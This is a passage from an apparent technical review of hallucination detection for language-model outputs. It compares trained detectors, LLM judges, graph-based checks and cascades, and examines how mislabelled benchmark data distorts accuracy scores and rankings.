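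But a language model usually extracts the graphs, so the process is only as repeatable as the extraction. Haskins and Adams set their extractor to its least random setting, which reduces variation between runs, but a new version of the model could still produce different graphs. Repeatability also doesn't ensure accuracy, because the extractor can make the same mistake on every run.

Noël and colleagues call an answer "provably grounded" if its graph fits entirely inside the combined graph of the source and the question. The proof covers only the graphs. If the extractor leaves a false claim such as "because of the drug" out of the answer's graph, the graph may still fit, and the audit trail will not show the error.

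Lavrinovics and colleagues doubt that pipelines will be robust if they prompt a language model at every step, since each step can introduce errors. KEA Explain's extractor, for example, receives both texts in one prompt, with instructions to represent similar triplets in the same way. This makes matching easier but could also turn "leads" into "led until June" before the graphs are compared.

Lavrinovics and colleagues therefore ask developers to report the error rate of each step. Agrawal reports results only for the whole system, as do Haskins and Adams, and Noël and colleagues leave measuring extraction errors to future work. Without those rates, a developer cannot tell whether to address a poor result by improving the extractor, changing the alignment threshold or matching in another way.

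## How far the human labels can be trusted

Nearly every accuracy score for every method depends on human labels, which can be wrong. If people mislabel an example in a test set, a detector that judges it correctly is marked wrong.

### Real errors and inserted errors

Developers build test sets in two main ways. They can have people look for unsupported statements in outputs that models wrote for ordinary tasks, or they can put errors into correct text.

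Real model outputs contain the kinds of errors that users encounter, but they are hard to label. An annotator has to read a long document and notice what may be only a few wrong words in a fluent summary, such as "because of the drug" in the Harlow example.

Inserted errors are much easier to label. For SummEdits, Laban and colleagues had an annotator confirm that a summary was correct, generated many small edits to it, and had the same annotator decide whether each edit made it wrong. The annotator already knew the document, so each further decision took little time. Laban and colleagues estimate that agreement between annotators was about 0.9 and that each example cost a twentieth as much as in earlier benchmarks.

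Other test sets use labels that no human has checked. HaluEval's developers told GPT-3.5 Turbo to write wrong answers and labelled all of them as hallucinated. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may fail to produce the error it was told to make, and that the supposedly correct examples in such test sets may also contain errors.

Inserted errors can also make a trained detector look too good. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model separately on HaluEval, on the question-answering part of RAGTruth and on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+. The last two contain real errors. Their published figures imply a balanced accuracy of 99.6% on HaluEval, about 81% on RAGTruth and about 74% on TRIVIA+. A judge without this training reached about 82%, 83% and 77% on the same benchmarks, so it found HaluEval's errors no easier to detect than RAGTruth's. HaluEval's errors probably carry traces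 of how GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, which a detector can learn from the training examples.

### LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth

Many of the scores for trained detectors come from LLM-AggreFact, whose test set has about 13,000 claims. Its ten original data sets cover news, dialogue, science, healthcare and other subjects, and later versions add RAGTruth. Models wrote most of the claims, and *MiniCheck* excluded data sets with inserted errors. Many teams of annotators labeled the claims, each following its own instructions, so similar claims in two of the data sets could have different labels.

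*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected 17,790 responses by giving the same 2,965 tasks to each of six models. The tasks were answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or nightlife business from structured data, and summarising news. Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related subject marked every unsupported span. They found at least one in 43% of the responses.

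Two annotators read each response, and a third review followed when they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, but their agreement on which spans were hallucinated was only 78.8%. If their mistakes were independent, each annotator mislabeled roughly 4% of the responses as a whole. But annotators who miss the same subtle error count as agreeing, so the true error rate could be higher.

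*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) both still rely on RAGTruth's labels to test new detectors. The first treats a response as hallucinated if annotators marked even one span of any kind, so one mistaken mark can change the label of a whole response. It also reports that the share of hallucinated answers in the question-answering part ranges from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Most of the errors in this part therefore come from models that were weak even in 2023.

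### How many labels are wrong

While reading GPT-4's explanations, Laban and colleagues noticed that it was sometimes right when it disagreed with the human labels. In AggreFact, a set of news summaries that later became part of LLM-AggreFact, GPT-4 had flagged 101 summaries labelled as consistent with their source. A human annotator found that GPT-4 had identified a real error in 80 of them.

Laban and colleagues conclude that at least 6% of AggreFact's labels are wrong, and elsewhere that more than 7% are. Both figures cover only errors that the original annotators missed and GPT-4 caught. They did not recheck the summaries that GPT-4 had passed, so they could not find errors that GPT-4 also missed or faithful summaries wrongly labelled as inconsistent.

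Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for labeling mistakes in both directions. They sampled 1,749 examples from the eleven data sets in LLM-AggreFact and three others, including HoVer, whose claims require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Four language models checked every example. When a model disagreed with the human label, another model assessed its reasoning. Two of the researchers then read only the 344 examples in which that reasoning seemed sound, spending about four minutes on each.

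| What the researchers concluded | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The example was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The two readers who sorted the examples agreed on only 52.4% of them at first, and the researchers had to recheck many examples to separate mistakes from real ambiguity.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the full data sets. They had sampled equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They had also used a model beforehand to remove the roughly 42% of statements that seemed impossible to verify on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to. The full data sets therefore probably contain more unclear statements than the sample did. The method also could not find wrong labels that all four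 models accepted.

More of the corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported than the reverse. Among the summaries of CNN articles, for example, the number labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. Annotators evidently miss errors and also reject supported claims, which the one-sided check by Laban and colleagues could not have shown.

### When people settle disagreements between labels and models

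The 2026 study *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance* used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 235 summaries from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. A summary counted as a conflict when the two models and the data set's label did not all agree. Two of the researchers then settled all 41 conflicts from QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 from SummEval by judging the summaries themselves.

The two adjudicators first worked separately. Each saw the original label and both models' verdicts, explanations and marked spans. They agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C conflicts and 83% of the SummEval ones, and discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, the case was settled by majority vote, where the original label, each model's verdict and each adjudicator's judgment counted as one vote.

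When both models disagreed with the label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. The results vary more with the models' verdict than with the data set. The table combines both data sets and includes cases in which only one model disagreed with the label.

| Original label | What one or both models concluded | Cases | Decided for the model or models |
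|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The summary contains an error | 78 | 72 |
| Hallucinated | The summary is faithful | 63 | 28 |

The adjudicators accepted nearly every error that a model flagged, but fewer than half of the verdicts that a summary had no errors. This may be because the flagged errors were real. A reader can confirm a specific error once it is pointed out, and the original annotators could easily have missed it.

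The models' reasons may also have swayed the adjudicators. Someone who has just read that "because of the drug" is unsupported will be suspicious of a phrase they might otherwise have accepted as a fair paraphrase. The researchers acknowledge that the reasons and spans can influence decisions. No comparison group judged the same summaries without the reasons and spans, so the size of this effect is unknown.

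Two other features of the design favoured the models. The adjudicators applied their own definitions of hallucination instead of a shared rule. And if both models' answers differed from the label and the adjudicators remained split, the final vote was always three to two against the label.

The decisions changed 22 of QAGS-C's 235 labels, or 9.4%. Gemini's accuracy on that data set rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. These gains are probably too large, for the reasons above. But nobody rechecked the summaries on which the label and both models agreed, which made up more than 80% of each data set, so any errors that all three missed remain. A better test would hide the labels and reasons from the adjudicators and mix in some of these undisputed summaries.

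### The dispute over what counts as an error

Some labels look wrong only because people apply different rules. Seo and colleagues sorted their ambiguous examples by the main cause of the doubt:

- In 38%, the source was incomplete or indirect, as when it gives only a surname and the claim gives the full name.
- In 30%, the wording had more than one reasonable meaning.
- In 20%, the answer depended on background knowledge.
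- In 10%, it depended on how exact a number had to be, such as whether "1000" is an acceptable report of 1000.3.

In one football example, a reader who knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United will accept the claim, but one who doesn't may reject it. The entailment guidelines described earlier cannot settle whether this nickname is common knowledge.

Inferences are similarly hard to label. RAGTruth's category for subtle additions covers inferred details and assumptions based on what is usual. If the Harlow summary had called the participants "adults with chronic pain", many readers would find that a natural assumption for a twelve-week pain trial, but the source doesn't give their ages or how long they had been in pain.

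Labeling rules conflict most clearly over true additions, which are correct details that the source doesn't contain. In RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues label these as hallucinations because models often get such details wrong and may have outdated knowledge. Their examples include naming a local officer whom the source doesn't name and stating without evidence that a restaurant takes credit cards. They separately mark spans that may be true so that users can choose to allow them. They also mark cases in which the model took a blank field in the structured data to mean "no". They count these as hallucinations too, although another team could reasonably have decided otherwise.

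These rules can change the result of a comparison between people and models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five data sets. It used four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and check each one. The claims were checked first against both the source and the web, then against the source alone.

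When the checkers could use only the source as evidence, human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' average on four data sets, on a scale from 0 to 1. On SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for the general public, the human summaries scored lower, at 0.69 compared with the models' average of 0.74. When the checkers could also use the web, the human score on SciNews rose to about the same level as on the other data sets.

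Liu and colleagues attribute the result to science writers adding accurate background that the paper leaves out, much as the BBC journalists did in the study by Maynez and colleagues. The result is consistent with that explanation, but GPT-5.4 made the judgments in all four methods, and people did not label the claims.

The task also differed between the data sets. The SciNews instructions were to explain technical terms in plain language, while those for the other four prohibited information from outside the source. A definition of "placebo" would help a general reader of the Harlow summary, but a source-only check would flag it. The check would be working as intended, but its score would not measure whether the writer did the job well.

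### How wrong labels distort the scores

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 outputs, 200 of them hallucinated. The annotators miss 50 of the hallucinated outputs and mark 20 faithful ones as hallucinated, so 7% of the labels are wrong.

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hallucinated | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Really faithful | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

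A perfect detector flags exactly the 200 hallucinated outputs. Its results match 930 of the 1,000 labels, so its measured accuracy is 93%. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 150/170 and 780/830, or 91%. Only 150 of its 200 flags match the labels, so its measured precision is 75%. A detector can score above 93% accuracy on this test only by repeating some of the annotators' mistakes.

For an imperfect detector, let *A* be its true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. If its mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes, then

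*measured accuracy* = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e*

The second term covers outputs on which the detector and the annotators make the same mistake. These outputs count as successes in the test. With *A* = 90% and *e* = 7%, measured accuracy is 84.4%. A detector with a true accuracy of 88% would score 82.7%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.7, but the better detector stays ahead on average.

The detectors' ranking can change if one repeats more of the annotators' mistakes than the other. The next table compares two detectors on the 1,000 outputs above.

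| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 930 correctly labelled outputs | 840 | 850 |
| Right about the 70 mislabelled outputs | 60 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Agrees with the wrong label | 10 | 40 |
| Measured accuracy | 85% | 89% |

Detector B is less accurate, but it appears to lead by four points because it repeats 40 of the annotators' mistakes. This could happen if B was trained on the same annotators' labels, or if it misses the same subtle errors that people do. With 7% of the labels wrong, a detector's measured lead must exceed 14 points to guarantee that it is more accurate. Wrong labels are unlikely to shift the lead that much, since one detector would have to copy all of them and the other none, but a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that a detector is better.

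Seo and colleagues found that the ranking of nine models changed after they corrected wrong labels in their sample and removed ambiguous examples. Before these changes, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck ranked second with a macro-F1 of 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. Afterwards, o1 ranked second with 85.4 and MiniCheck fifth with 81.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first both times.

The cleaned ranking may be biased in the opposite direction. Seo and colleagues rechecked only labels that general language models had disputed, so the corrections were likely to help models that reason similarly. Their ranking leaves out the four models that had selected the examples, but two of them come from the same company as o1.

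### TRIVIA+ and deliberately wrong labels

Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ partly to study label errors under controlled conditions. It contains three language models' answers to questions supplied with source text. The sources average 9,300 characters and run up to 94,000, compared with a maximum of about 2,800 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth. To find more hallucinations, the researchers chose questions where one model's answer shared few words with the known correct answer. This selection may leave out some subtle errors, although detectors did about equally well at different levels of overlap.

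The long sources made labelling difficult. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels for each sentence and later removed the least reliable annotators. The final labels should be more accurate than these early figures suggest, but Chen and colleagues call them "clean" without giving an error rate.

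All six detectors tested did worse on sources longer than 5,000 characters. The basic judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on the shortest sources to 0.62, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Part of this drop might come from worse labels, since annotators also find long sources harder.

TRIVIA+ comes with four extra sets of labels that contain deliberate or known errors:

- One uses a language model's verdicts in place of human labels. These are right 74.9% of the time.
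- One restores the labels of particular annotators wherever the majority overruled them, as if those annotators had been poorly trained.
- One restores overruled labels at random, as if quality control had been weak.
- One reverses labels at random.

In the last three sets, 15% of the labels are wrong. In the abstract of the published version, Chen and colleagues count only three sets, all with errors that depend on the example, and leave out the random reversals.

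Test labels taken from a judge's verdicts were the most misleading. A version of the judge with three examples in its prompt had an accuracy of 74% against the clean labels and 93% against the judge-made ones. Its score was higher on the judge-made labels because it shared the mistakes of the model that wrote them, as Detector B shared the mistakes of its annotators.

Randomly reversing labels lowered the scores about as much as the formula predicts. The basic judge, with a true accuracy of 74.9%, should score 67.4% when 15% of the labels are wrong, and it scored 66.4%. The random reversals also changed how the detectors ranked by F1. The fine-tuned model came last of five on the clean labels and first after the reversals, although all five scores were then within about 0.01 of each other.

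Wrong labels in the training data did less damage. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, while the performance of judges given a few labelled examples in the prompt barely changed. The results show no clear difference between random errors and errors concentrated on hard examples, although Chen and colleagues state in their introduction that errors on hard examples are the harmful kind.

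The basic judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed prompt and no labelled examples, had the highest F1 on TRIVIA+. In the original RAGTruth experiments, by contrast, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model easily beat GPT-4 Turbo. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to stronger language models and a carefully written prompt. The fine-tuned model still led on RAGTruth's question-answering examples, but some of that lead may come from learning how RAGTruth's annotators decide doubtful cases. A judge has no information about those conventions unless its prompt states them, and learning them would not make a detector more useful to someone whose own rules differ.

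## The methods compared on accuracy, location of errors and cost

No study seems to have tested trained detectors, judges, inspection of explanations and graph comparison on the same outputs. *GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, comparing judges, trained detectors and two triplet methods on seven data sets. One triplet method is GraphEval, and the other is the paper's own system, also called GraphCheck. This system extracts triplets from both the source and the claim, and a small neural network turns each resulting graph into a list of numbers. A general language model takes these numbers and both texts as input, so it can still find a fact that the extractor missed.

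The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with the average length of the claims in brackets.

| Method | Average of seven data sets | AggreFact-CNN (55 words) | SummEval (63 words) | SciFact (12 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 73.6 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 87.2 |
| GraphCheck with Llama 3.3 | 71.1 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 89.4 |
| MiniCheck | 68.1 | 63.7 | 74.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 alone as judge | 65.3 | 53.5 | 57.6 | 85.7 |
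| GraphEval | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 68.4 |
| AlignScore | 63.7 | 54.1 | 62.2 | 71.7 |

GraphEval did best on AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, but only 57 summaries in that set are hallucinated, and misjudging one more of them would erase its lead over Claude. It trailed MiniCheck on the other set of news summaries and did worst on the scientific claims, which are too short to split into many parts.

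GraphCheck raised Llama 3.3's average by 5.8 points. GraphCheck's neural network was trained on MiniCheck's synthetic examples, so some of this gain may come from the training rather than the graphs. Chen and colleagues attribute GraphCheck's weaker results on the two sets of summaries to facts lost during extraction.

Nobody inspected explanations in that test. Thorat and colleagues scored explanations and also ran two trained detectors on the same 4,241 summaries. AlignScore gave the right verdict on 57.4% of the summaries, MiniCheck on 60.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 73.7%, but the test included no graph method. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six methods on the same 600 answers, but none used graphs, and most of the test did not involve a source document.

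Methods that compare two graphs have mostly been tested against weak baselines. Noël and colleagues compared HalluGraph with an entailment model and two simple similarity measures, and Haskins and Adams compared KEA Explain only with GraphEval's methods. Neither result shows how well a graph comparison would perform against a strong judge.

### FaithLens against larger models

The best comparison of trained detectors with judges comes from Si and colleagues, who tested five detectors and ten general models on twelve data sets. They used Seo and colleagues' corrected version of the labels. The table shows selected results, with macro-F1 in per cent and the cost of checking 1,200 claims.

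| Model | Average macro-F1 | Lowest score on any data set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens, 8 billion parameters | 86.4 | 79.0 | $0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 72.7 | $15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 84.4 | 76.8 | $1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 73.6 | $11.4 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 67.8 | $8.8 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | 70.0 | not given |
| FactCG | 78.2 | 68.1 | not given |
| o1 | 76.8 | 65.8 | $140.6 |
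| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | not given |

FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is only 0.3 points, or about four verdicts in 1,200. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the twelve data sets, FaithLens on four, and they tied on one. FaithLens has the better average mainly because of its scores on one-sentence BBC summaries (79.0 against 72.7) and meeting summaries (87.2 against 79.8). FaithLens's developers also ran the test, so it is safest to treat the two models as about equally accurate.

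The difference in cost is much larger, at about 150 to 1. However, the $0.1 covers only the minutes that a rented graphics processor, at $0.80 an hour, spends on the checks. Keeping one running for a 30-day month would cost $576, enough for about 45,000 checks by GPT-5.2. A team with fewer outputs than that a month would save money with FaithLens only if it could rent the processor for short periods. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the team would need no hardware of its own, but macro-F1 is two points lower.

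### Newer models and decision models

Several companies released decision models in 2026. These models choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "supported" and "unsupported", and return a probability for each without writing any text. In November 2026 they held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, with balanced accuracies of 78.5% to 79.5%.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report a score of 79.5% for a system that combines two decision models with a strong general model. They founded the company that sells the system. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the general model alone scored 79.6% and the whole system scored 80.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The uncertainty in the system's score on the full test is about two points, which is larger than the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard.

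These scores cannot be compared with FaithLens's 86.4, because the leaderboard uses balanced accuracy and uncorrected labels. Progress on this benchmark seems slow, since FactCG reached 77.2% on the same eleven data sets in 2025, but wrong labels may hide some of the improvement.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, tested the decision model Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims, compared with about $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra, but it wrongly accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 14%.

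In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that Perplexity's Decider and the general model GPT-6 Sol had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%, on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, but made different kinds of errors. Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful ones, while GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Checking the whole set cost $0.09 with Decider and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol.

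### The Harlow summary under each method

The next table shows how each design would probably handle the three errors in the Harlow summary and its correct figure of 120 patients. The entries come from reasoning about how the methods work, not from tests, and a particular model could do better or worse. The trained detector in the table returns one score per sentence.

| Part of the summary | Trained detector | Judge | Inspecting the explanation | Triplets against the source text | Triplets against a source graph |
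|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "because of the drug" (unsupported) | Tends to miss: the rest of the sentence matches the source | Can catch, if it connects the claim with the placebo result | Can confirm a flag, but cannot recover a missed error | Can catch, if the extractor keeps the cause | Can catch, if the extractor keeps the cause, because no source triplet states one |
| "leads" (contradicted) | Tends to miss: one word differs | Can catch, by reading "until June" | Easy to confirm: the source has a conflicting passage | Can catch: the triplet isolates the error | Tends to miss, if the alignment merges "leads" with "led until June" |
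| "the health ministry will fund" (unsupported) | Can catch: the source mentions no ministry | Can catch, but may pass it if it learned of the funding in training | Harder to confirm: there is no passage to quote | Can catch: nothing supports the triplet | Can catch: the ministry is not in the source graph |
| "120 patients" (correct) | May wrongly flag: the number is not in the source | Can pass, by adding 60 and 60, but may flag if it must quote the number | Can expose a false alarm: the reader does the addition | May wrongly flag: a small model may not add | Wrongly flags, if the program matches triplets one at a time |

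The wrong word "leads" is in the same sentence as the claim about the ministry's funding, so a detector that flags the sentence because of the funding claim also appears to have caught the error about Dr Mensah. An editor who deleted the funding claim and did not run the check again would leave "leads" in place.

Inspecting the explanation can only complement the other four methods, because it needs a flag to work on.

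### What each method returns to a reader

An editor who sees only a single score for the Harlow summary learns that something is probably wrong and then has to compare all three sentences with the source. A span such as "leads" shows where to look but not what the source has instead. A failed triplet, (Dr Mensah, leads, trial), shows which claim failed, but the editor may have to find the wording it came from in the summary. A reason can supply the missing fact that Dr Mensah led the trial until June.

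The amount of detail also depends on what the developer requests. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance* used a prompt that requested only the first unsupported span the model could find. On the Harlow summary, a correct answer to that prompt would mark one error and leave two unmarked.

*InFi-Check* (2026) presents a trained checker that returns the evidence, the type of error, a justification and a correction. For "leads", the correction could be "led the trial until June". The claim about the ministry has no such correction, because the source does not say who will pay for the study.

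Methods that locate errors within an answer may do so inaccurately. LettuceDetect and the claim-based system by Yu and colleagues both scored much lower for locating errors than for classifying whole answers. Span scores, which measure how well a method locates errors, are therefore a better guide for users who need the location.

Extra steps can also make a method much slower without making it more accurate. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) compared HHEM with KnowHalu, a method that collects evidence through a series of queries before judging an answer. On 1,000 question-answering examples from HaluEval, KnowHalu took about eight hours for the queries and three for the judging, and its accuracy was 75% to 77%, depending on the form of the evidence. HHEM reached 77% in ten minutes. The examples were short answers with artificial errors, so KnowHalu's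 extra steps might be more useful on harder material.

### When hallucinations are rare

The detector in the example of 100 summaries caught 75% of the hallucinated ones and wrongly flagged 12.5% of the faithful ones. Whether its flags are worth reading depends on how common hallucinations are. If *h* is the share of outputs that are hallucinated, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

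*precision* = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

When 2% of outputs are hallucinated, the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinations is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.1225), the 11% found earlier. A person would have to read about 138 of every 1,000 outputs to find 15 hallucinations.

The table shows the formula's results for this detector and for the two models that Liu and colleagues found to have the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth. The calculation assumes that each model's error rates don't change as hallucinations become rarer.

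| Share of outputs hallucinated | Precision, example detector | Precision, Decider | Precision, GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 84% | 45% |
| 10% | 40% | 70% | 27% |
| 5% | 24% | 53% | 15% |
| 2% | 11% | 30% | 6% |

If 20 of 1,000 outputs (2%) contained hallucinations, Decider would flag about 45 outputs and miss six of the 20. GPT-6 Sol would flag about 301 and miss one. For each additional hallucination GPT-6 Sol found, a reader would have to check about 50 more flagged outputs. The extra checking could be worthwhile for summaries of clinical trials, but probably not for summaries of routine meetings.

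For half its flags to be correct at this rate, the example detector would have to flag no more than 1.5% of faithful outputs while still catching 75% of hallucinated ones.

Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026, Vectara's leaderboard showed hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models of four large American developers. At those rates, 29% to 59% of the example detector's flags would be correct. But Vectara uses deliberately hard articles and measures the rates with its own detector, so users still need to estimate the rate for their own material by reading a sample.

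### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A cheap model can check everything and pass only its doubtful cases to a more expensive one, an arrangement called a cascade. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per output, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the system escalates a share *s* of the outputs, the average cost is

*cost* = *c*₁ + *sc*₂

When the first check is very cheap, the share that the system escalates determines nearly all of the cost.

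*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this design with Jev as the first model. Jev assigns probabilities to "supported" and "unsupported", and the higher of the two is its confidence *q*. If *q* reaches a threshold *t*, Jev's verdict stands. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judges the item without seeing Jev's answer, and its verdict is final. In the paper's timing test, which also included other kinds of judging, Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and typically took 0.15 seconds per judgment, compared with $12.18 and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

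To choose *t*, a user runs both models on about 100 labelled examples of their own material. For each possible threshold, the user scores every example as 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 Astra is right, and 0 otherwise. The simple rule picks the lowest threshold at which the average score, *d*, is at least −0.02, meaning a loss of no more than two points. A stricter rule allows for the small number of examples by requiring

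*d* − 1.645 × *sd*/√*n* ≥ −0.02

where *sd* is the standard deviation of the scores and *n* is the number of examples. In the study's simulations, which used choices between pairs of answers, the stricter rule cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%.

On 3,000 HaluEval answers with supplied evidence, Jev agreed with 87.3% of the labels and GPT-6 Astra with 88.4%. With *t* at 0.9, the cascade escalated 17% of the answers and kept 99.8% of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy at 20% of its cost. Only 129 of the 3,000 answers were longer than 20 words.

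The results on longer text were much weaker. On 400 summaries of HaluEval documents, Jev matched 69.8% of the labels, GPT-4.1 mini 69.0% and GPT-5.4 69.3%. Li and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra on these summaries. GPT-5.4 costs about a hundred times as much as Jev, so escalating to it would make sense only if it were right about the summaries on which Jev was unsure. Some of the disagreement may be due to wrong labels. A team member rechecked a sample of the short answers, including 26 where both Jev and GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with the label, and found that the evidence did not support the label in 24 of those 26.

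It is also uncertain how much the confidence score helps. Do Rosario and Atef built a similar cascade and tested it on LLM-AggreFact. It scored 74.1% at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, compared with 73.8% at $8.93 for GPT-6 Astra alone, but escalating claims at random did about as well at the same cost. The cascade also passed 19% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. Choosing the threshold on the same claims used for scoring raised the cascade's score to 75.8%, so this practice can overstate accuracy by nearly two points.

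Confidence was more useful in the RAGTruth test by Liu and colleagues. Their cascade sent the cases Decider was least confident about to another decision model. It reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, two points above either Decider or GPT-6 Sol alone, and cost less than 4% as much as GPT-6 Sol. They chose and ordered the models using the whole test set, so part of this gain may not carry over to new data.

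This kind of cascade cannot correct an error to which the first model assigns high confidence. Across all the kinds of hallucination in that study, GPT-6 Sol made 69% of its errors with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, while four of the five decision models made 10% to 30% of theirs at that level. A general model's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to which cases need a second check.

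When false alarms are the main problem, it makes more sense to escalate the flagged outputs than the doubtful ones. Suppose the example detector checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of them hallucinated, and sends the 138 it flags to a judge that catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of faithful outputs. If the two models' mistakes are independent, about 26 flags remain and about half are correct, up from 11%. But the judge misses one or two of the hallucinations the detector caught, so recall falls from 75% to about 68%. Models often make the same mistakes, so the improvement in precision would probably be smaller in practice.

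A person can review the flagged outputs instead of the judge, and an explanation makes each flag quicker to check. Neither the person nor the judge will find the five hallucinations that the first detector passed if they review only flagged outputs. To look for those, they also have to check some of the passed outputs, starting with the ones closest to the threshold.

### Which conditions favour which method

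A small trained detector or a decision model suits large numbers of short outputs, especially if a program rather than a person will act on the verdict. A detector that runs on the user's own computer is the natural choice for confidential documents. A decision model used through an online service is easier to set up and costs a few cents per 1,000 checks.

Checking each sentence or claim separately works better for long summaries that are mostly right but contain one wrong detail. On AggreFact-CNN, the system by Hobbs and Hinson scored 76.5%, compared with 63.9% to 67.8% for the six published systems with the highest overall averages. It caught 33 of the 57 hallucinated summaries, while one of its decision models caught 21 when checking each summary whole. This strictness also led the system to reject more supported claims from Wikipedia. It accepted only 71% of them, while the same decision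 model accepted 88%. Splitting may be unnecessary with a strong general model, since the one in this system scored 75.0% on a sample of the news summaries when checking them whole.

A judge or FaithLens is more useful to an editor who plans to correct the text, because both can explain their verdicts. A span detector suits a program that highlights suspect words as someone reads. It is also the better choice for code if it was trained on code, because the judges tested on code located few of the errors.

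If a missed error would do serious harm and there are few documents, the cost of the model hardly matters. A judge with a low miss rate is preferable, even if it raises many false alarms. A person should still compare the important claims in the outputs it passes with the source.

The case for graph comparison is strongest when the evidence is already a knowledge graph, because no information can be lost in extracting one from prose. *KG-Guard* (2026) describes a detector for answers based on such graphs. On one of three sets of questions, the detector's F1 was 22.8 points higher than that of GPT-5 mini as a judge. On the other two, it was within 1.2 points of the best method. Among ordinary documents, graph comparison is most likely to work on those full of names, dates and amounts, such as leases, where the typical error is a name that doesn't appear in the source.
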